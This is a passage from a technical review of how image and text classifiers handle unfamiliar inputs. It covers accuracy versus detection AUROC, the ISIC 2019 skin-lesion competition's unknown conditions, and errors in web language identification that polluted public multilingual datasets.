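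How a network is made more accurate also seems to matter. ResNets differ mainly in depth, so the near-perfect correlation that Vaze and colleagues found within that family could mean that deeper networks are better at both classification and detection. Krumpl and colleagues held depth fixed, which removes that source of correlation. Their result doesn't contradict the one from Vaze and colleagues, but it rules out the claim that raising accuracy by any method improves detection.

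Pretraining data may have inflated the earlier correlations. Some of the networks in Galil and colleagues' study were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, also the source of the unknown classes. Such networks would tend to be more accurate and, like EVA02-L, may already have seen some of the "unknown" classes. Galil and colleagues found that this pretraining improved detection, but part of the improvement may not carry over to classes that are new to the network. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

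The correlations are also hard to compare. Galil and colleagues had one average AUROC per network, whereas Krumpl and colleagues appear to have pooled the results of all scores and datasets. Pooling adds variation that has nothing to do with accuracy. If differences between networks account for less than 21% of the variation, then even a perfect linear relationship between accuracy and each network's average AUROC would give a pooled correlation below $\sqrt{0.21}$, or about 0.46. Relative to that limit, 0.38 is fairly strong, so it does not indicate a much weaker relationship than the 0.65 from the 525 classifiers. The overall figure of 0.04 is low by either standard, because the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

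Finally, a correlation that holds for one score may not hold for another. Galil and colleagues found that using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence made detection worse for most networks but improved it by 10.6% for their best one, a large vision transformer. ODIN also helped many networks and harmed others. Changing the score can therefore change how the networks rank without changing their accuracy.

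None of these studies could change accuracy alone. Changing a network's size, data or training recipe may affect both accuracy and AUROC. In their study, Galil and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they compared networks with the same design and training except for one step. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the output of another, consistently improved detection in these pairs, but the comparison doesn't show whether higher accuracy caused the gain. Zhu and colleagues' single network is a reason not to assume that accuracy and detection improve together, since its detection got worse while its loss on held-out images was still improving.

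### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Comparing classifiers with the same accuracy is a stricter test of whether accuracy predicts OOD behaviour. Vaze and colleagues report such a pair for 100 bird species, with other species as the unknown classes.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | AUROC, easy unknown species | AUROC, harder unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an open-set method | 85.9% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
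| Trained in the usual way, scored by largest logit | 86.2% | 88.3% | 79.3% |

The classifiers differ by 0.3 points in accuracy but by about four to five points in AUROC. They also use different scores, so the AUROC gap may come from the scores as much as from the networks.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers had almost the same held-out accuracy, but their accuracy varied more on some kinds of shifted input, such as photographs with artificial damage. Many different networks can fit the training data and do about equally well on the held-out test, and the random numbers determine which one training produces. The shifted images still had a correct label, so these tests don't measure how much such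 networks would differ on new classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for properties of a network that are more informative than its accuracy. They measured neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class gather closely around their average and the averages spread out evenly. They compared networks trained by several methods, some of which teach a network to estimate its confidence or to abstain. For every pair of networks, they calculated how much this geometry differed and how much the ranking of 22 detection scores differed.

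The correlation between the two kinds of difference ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method and network design, and from 0.32 to 0.59 after controlling for in-distribution performance. Different detectors can therefore work best for networks with similar performance, and the networks' features give some indication of which. This result concerns the choice of detector, not which network has the lower hallucination rate, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that the association may not be causal.

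### From an AUROC to a hallucination rate

Even if accuracy and AUROC were perfectly correlated, neither would determine the hallucination rate at the threshold in use. For example, three networks can all have an AUROC of 0.90 and bell-shaped scores, but have different hallucination rates because they differ in how widely the scores of OOD inputs spread.

| Spread of OOD scores, relative to in-distribution scores | AUROC | Hallucination rate on new-class inputs at 95% coverage |
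|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 0.90 | 66% |
| Equal | 0.90 | 43% |
| Twice as wide | 0.90 | 27% |

When the spread is narrower, more OOD scores lie just below the typical in-distribution score, so they pass a threshold set low enough for 95% coverage.

An engineer may also keep the old threshold when replacing a network, and then coverage changes too. A new network trained on blended pictures may label more photographs correctly but with lower confidence, so at the old threshold it withholds many of those correct answers. It will probably also withhold more of its answers to airplanes, which lowers its hallucination rate. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and hallucination rate would conclude that the new network is better at both tasks, and would need to check coverage to see that it no longer answers many of the photographs it labels correctly.

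## Classifiers observed on inputs nobody selected for them

In the experiments and benchmarks described so far, researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs and could have chosen easier or harder ones. A dermatologist's patients and the pages a web crawler downloads aren't chosen to suit a test. Evidence from such settings is scarcer and messier, because often nobody knows the right labels.

Two well-documented cases are a 2019 competition in diagnosing skin lesions and the sorting of web text by language. The competition only partly reflects real use because its organisers assembled the test images, although they took them from skin clinics and included conditions missing from the training data. The sorting of web text was real use, and people later trained language models on the results.

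### Skin lesions with no matching label

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gave the competing teams 25,331 magnified photographs of skin lesions from clinics in Vienna and Barcelona for training. Each had one of eight diagnoses, three of them cancers. The test set had 8,238 other photographs, and some showed conditions outside the eight, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* gives their number as 2,047, a quarter of the test set. The teams could assign these photographs to a ninth category, "not trained", which amounts to abstaining.

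In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the algorithms that 64 teams submitted. The table gives averages over the top 25.

| True diagnosis | Labeled correctly | Labeled "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (cancer) | 70% | 2.8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma (cancer) | 82% | 3.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (cancer) | 48% | 8.1% |
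| Mole | 81% | 1.8% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun damage) | 51% | 6.9% |
| Benign keratosis | 55% | 5.2% |
| Dermatofibroma | 67% | 7.0% |
| Vascular lesion | 60% | 4.7% |
| None of the eight | 11% | 11% |

Coverage was between 92% and 98%, depending on the diagnosis, and the hallucination rate on the unknown conditions was 89%, meaning the algorithms flagged only 11% of them. Combalia and colleagues note that 11% is about what an algorithm would get by choosing among the nine categories at random. A better comparison is an algorithm that abstains at random with the same coverage. It would flag only 2% to 8% of the unknown conditions, so the real algorithms did slightly better than chance.

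The algorithms often gave the unknown conditions a wrong diagnosis of cancer. They labelled 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma, for a total of 47.1%, or about 960 of the 2,047 photographs. Most of the unknown conditions were harmless, and Combalia and colleagues warn that a clinic relying on the algorithms might have biopsied nearly half of them. This is a projection, because the photographs came from archives and the results affected no patient's treatment.

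The share varied with the condition. The middle column below adds up the three cancer labels.

| Unknown condition | Labeled as a cancer | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Scar | 57% | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) |
| Normal variant, such as darker or lighter skin | 53% | Melanoma (31%) |
| Inflammatory disease | 48% | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) |
| Benign growth | 39% | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) |
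| Infection | 30% | Benign keratosis (18%) |

Combalia and colleagues think colour is the likely reason, since basal cell carcinomas are pink and so are most of the unknown conditions. Pinkness may largely distinguish this cancer from the other seven diagnoses. The errors fit this explanation but do not prove it. To test it, someone would have to change the colours in the photographs and see whether the labels changed.

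### The top three algorithms flagged almost nothing

Eighteen dermatologists also classified photographs from the test set, with the same nine categories to choose from. The table gives the share labeled correctly.

| True diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
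| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| None of the eight | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms beat the average dermatologist on all four of these known diagnoses, but they labeled 99% of the unknown conditions as one of the eight known diagnoses. The top 25 algorithms flagged more unknown conditions than the average for all algorithms, so higher-ranked algorithms were not always worse at this. The dermatologists also hallucinated, at a rate of 74%, so the task is hard even for people who have often seen scars and eczema.

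To prepare for the ninth category, the winning team collected extra training photographs of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign conditions, but its algorithm flagged only 1.6% of the unknown conditions in the test. Like the "anything else" label trained on cups and skyscrapers, the extra category covered little beyond the kinds of images it was trained on.

The scoring may have contributed. The organisers ranked the algorithms by balanced accuracy, which is the share labeled correctly in each category, averaged over the nine categories. An algorithm that never flags anything therefore loses only a ninth of the possible score. Suppose a team has a weak detector that flags 11% of the unknown conditions and 5% of the known ones, and the algorithm would have labeled half of those flagged known ones correctly. Using the detector raises accuracy in the ninth category by 11 points, which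 adds 1.2 points to the average, but it lowers accuracy in each of the other eight by 2.5 points, which subtracts 2.2. The team would score higher with the detector off, even though a patient with an unknown condition, such as a scar, might prefer it on.

Unknown conditions explain only part of why the algorithms did worse than in earlier tests. Median balanced accuracy over all submissions was 68% on the Vienna photographs, which come from an older benchmark. On the Barcelona photographs, which vary more in quality, it was 49% for the eight known diagnoses and 42% when the ninth category, for unknown conditions, was included. So 19 points of the 26-point drop occurred on the known diagnoses alone, even though both hospitals had supplied training data.

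A quarter of the test photographs were outside the eight diagnoses, and between 23% and 24% of the top 25 algorithms' answers were hallucinated. This isn't an estimate for any clinic, because the organisers decided how many photographs of unknown conditions to include. The 89% depends on which conditions they chose, but not on how many photographs of them they included.

### Medical tests since then

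Some later work on the ISIC data leaves out the unknown conditions. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* tests its classifier on a fifth of the 25,331 photographs with known diagnoses, so none of the test inputs belong to a new class.

*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* uses the official test set but excludes the unknown conditions. It reports a balanced accuracy of 65.0%, against 63.6% for the 2019 winner, and concludes that the new method is at least on par, though it warns that the protocols differ. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the winner's 63.6% is an average over nine categories, including one in which it scored 1.6%. Its average over the other eight must have been (9 × 63.6 − 1.6)/8, or about 71%, well above 65.0%.

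*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a medical benchmark built specifically for unfamiliar inputs. It tests 24 methods for detecting them, on 14 datasets and with three kinds of classifier. One recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, another names the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third tells people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their brain scans. The unfamiliar inputs for the third include scans of brains with strokes or tumours, and scans of hearts and abdomens. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods chosen for their results on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, will probably do worse than others on medical images.

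They also want detectors to flag some inputs that still have a correct label, such as surgical video obscured by smoke. Hospitals often have too little data to train a network to handle such changes. In the radar study, though, such a detector often withheld more correct answers than wrong ones, so its value depends on how accurate the classifier is on the flagged inputs.

One dataset used by Gutbrod and colleagues consists of CT scans of people whose MRI scans served as in-distribution data. Each person's diagnosis is the same for both scans, but CT shows less of the brain shrinkage that the classifier needs, so they group the CT scans with the new classes. FPR95 counts every accepted CT scan as an error, but an accepted scan is a hallucination only if the classifier's diagnosis is wrong, so FPR95 could overstate the hallucination rate.

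As with ImageNet benchmarks, the researchers chose the datasets. The results can help a hospital compare detectors, but they don't measure how often smoke, tumours or the wrong organ would turn up in its own scans.

### Web text in the wrong language, or in none

Developers who want to train a language model in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, first need Oromo text. They usually download a large part of the web and run a language identifier on it, a classifier that labels each page or sentence with a language.

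Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, ran a language classifier at Google on about 100 billion documents that nobody had selected for it. The classifier covered 224 languages and had a median F1 of 96.8% on held-out sentences. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For Oromo, precision is the share of sentences labeled as Oromo that are Oromo, and recall is the share of Oromo sentences that the classifier finds.

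People who spoke the languages, or closely related ones, then checked samples from seventeen of the resulting collections. The median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. The share was 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script, and 0% for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles Portuguese. A unique script didn't always help. Only 16% of the sentences labeled Cherokee were in Cherokee, partly because people use Cherokee letters that look like Latin ones to decorate text in other languages.

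Much of this could happen even if every web page looked just like the training text. Caswell and colleagues give an invented example in which a classifier finds 99% of the pages in a rare language and wrongly assigns 0.01% of all other pages to it. The table compares a test set of 100 equally common languages with the web.

| | Balanced test set | The web |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the rare language | 10,000 | 10,000 |
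| Other pages | 990,000 | About 100 billion |
| Pages correctly assigned to the language | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pages wrongly assigned to it | 99 | About 10 million |
| Share of the collection in the right language | 99% | 0.1% |

Raising recall to 100% would add only 100 correct pages. For half of the pages collected from the web to be correct, the classifier could assign at most about one in ten million of the other pages to the rare language. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming a rate that low would take about 30 million test pages in other languages with no mistakes.

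A precision of 5.5% is therefore not enough to show that the classifier had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. The contents of the collections are better evidence. Caswell and colleagues used simple text patterns to estimate how much of each collection was noise of particular kinds.

| Collection | What the pattern matched | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Dimli" | HTML code | 93.1% |
| "Varhadi" | Garbled text from PDF files | 90.8% |
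| "Lambadi" | Text with a space between the letters | 72.1% |
| "Oromo" | The word "essay" | 64.4% |
| "Bodo" | The same few characters over and over | 50.9% |

The classifier mistook English for Oromo, for example, because it counts short runs of characters, and "essa" is the fifth most common run of four letters in its Oromo training text. Half of the sentences in the "Oromo" collection contained the word "essay" at least three times, and most of those were English. The classifier would rarely make this mistake on ordinary English sentences, but the web has an enormous number of pages, including many that offer to write students' essays.

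The language classifier gives hallucinated answers for both HTML code and English sentences, even though only the English has a right label on its list of languages. This happens because most of its training text came from cleaner sources than the open web.

### Filtering the collections

Caswell and colleagues tried three ways of dealing with the classifier's errors. They measured precision on the crawled text and recall on clean held-out sentences.

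| Rule for keeping a sentence | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5.5% | 100% |
| At least 20% of its words are on a word list for the language | 52.5% | 98.5% |
| It has at least one word typical of that language and rare elsewhere | 47.5% | 92.0% |
| A larger neural network also assigns it to the language | 71.2% | 98.7% |

The real loss of correct sentences may be greater than the last column shows, because web text is messier than the held-out sentences. No rule was best for every language. For Oromo, the first word-list rule raised precision to 78%, while the larger network reached 33%. For Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi, the same word-list rule reached 3% and the larger network 83%. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, precision stayed at 0% under all three.

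On held-out sentences, the larger network's average F1 was only about 1.5 points higher than that of a classifier like the original. An engineer who saw only those scores would hardly expect such an improvement on the web. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the network was a second check on sentences the first classifier had already accepted.

### What ended up in public datasets

Other datasets had problems similar to those in Google's crawl. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked 205 single-language samples, usually of about 100 lines, from five public datasets. Fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87 of the samples, and 15 samples had no correct sentences. Three of the datasets pair sentences with translations, so some of their errors are bad translations. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain only single-language text.

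| | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, counting every language equally | 6.3% | 16.0% |
| Not language at all, counting every language equally | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| Correct, counting every language equally | 87.2% | 72.4% |
| Correct, weighting languages by their amount of text | 98.7% | 92.7% |

The last row looks much better because English and a few other large languages dominate it. Someone who draws random sentences from all of mC4 will mostly see good text and may never notice that the Hawaiian part is largely Twi, a language of Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues give this as an example of a classifier assigning text in a language it didn't cover to another language on its list. The cat-and-dog network makes the same error with an airplane, but here people also published the mislabeled text as a Hawaiian dataset.

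The percentages are rough because volunteers checked the samples, and some of the volunteers did not know the languages. They also deliberately concentrated on the smallest collections, so the figure of 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all languages.

These audits also can't provide a hallucination rate. They start from text the classifier has already accepted, so they measure the share of its answers that are wrong. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many pages of HTML code or unlisted languages the classifier received, including those that later filters removed. The coverage is also unknown, because measuring it would require counting all the Aymara or Oromo on the web. The ISIC test has a known label for every photograph and so gives a rate, but its share of hallucinated answers depends on an artificial mixture of photographs, not the mixture a classifier would receive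 in use.

There is some evidence that bad labels harm models trained on the data. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the quality of the collections with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the five datasets and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the product of the two. One would expect this if bad labels waste training data. But languages with poor collections may also be harder to translate for other reasons, and 21 languages are too few to separate the explanations.

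Cleaning the data afterwards can remove much of what the developers wanted. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the worst collections in one dataset with a larger neural network, median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. Filtering cut the Oromo collection from 22,000 sentences to 1,000, and only a third of those were in Oromo.

### Language identification in 2026

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight popular language identifiers on lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labeled by more than eighty volunteers. They conclude that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages, and that no identifier does well on every kind of text.

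CommonLID improves the labels, but it leaves out much of the material that filled the "Dimli" and "Varhadi" collections. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues filtered out short and noisy documents before the volunteers saw them, and later removed lines that contained only numbers, web addresses or emoji. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an identifier confuses two languages, but not how often it assigns a language to text that isn't language. The researchers also used existing identifiers to find text for the volunteers, who would have taken far too long to find their own languages by reading random web pages. Text that all of those identifiers missed can't appear in the test, which the researchers name as a key limitation.

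Even native speakers don't always agree on a single right label. Of the 67,625 lines that more than one volunteer labeled, 3.2% got conflicting labels, and more than half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. Volunteers also labeled the phrase "Post a Comment" as five different languages, probably because they had selected whole pages at once.

Some developers don't use a classifier where they expect it to fail. Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are so similar that identifiers often confuse them, so *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) assigns every text from a Croatian web domain to the Croatian collection. The paper also found that a specialised classifier told these languages apart more reliably than large language models did. Elsewhere in its automatic labeling, it uses Chow's rule, labeling a text "Mix" when no label's probability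 is above a threshold, which is 0.8 in one case and 0.6 in another.
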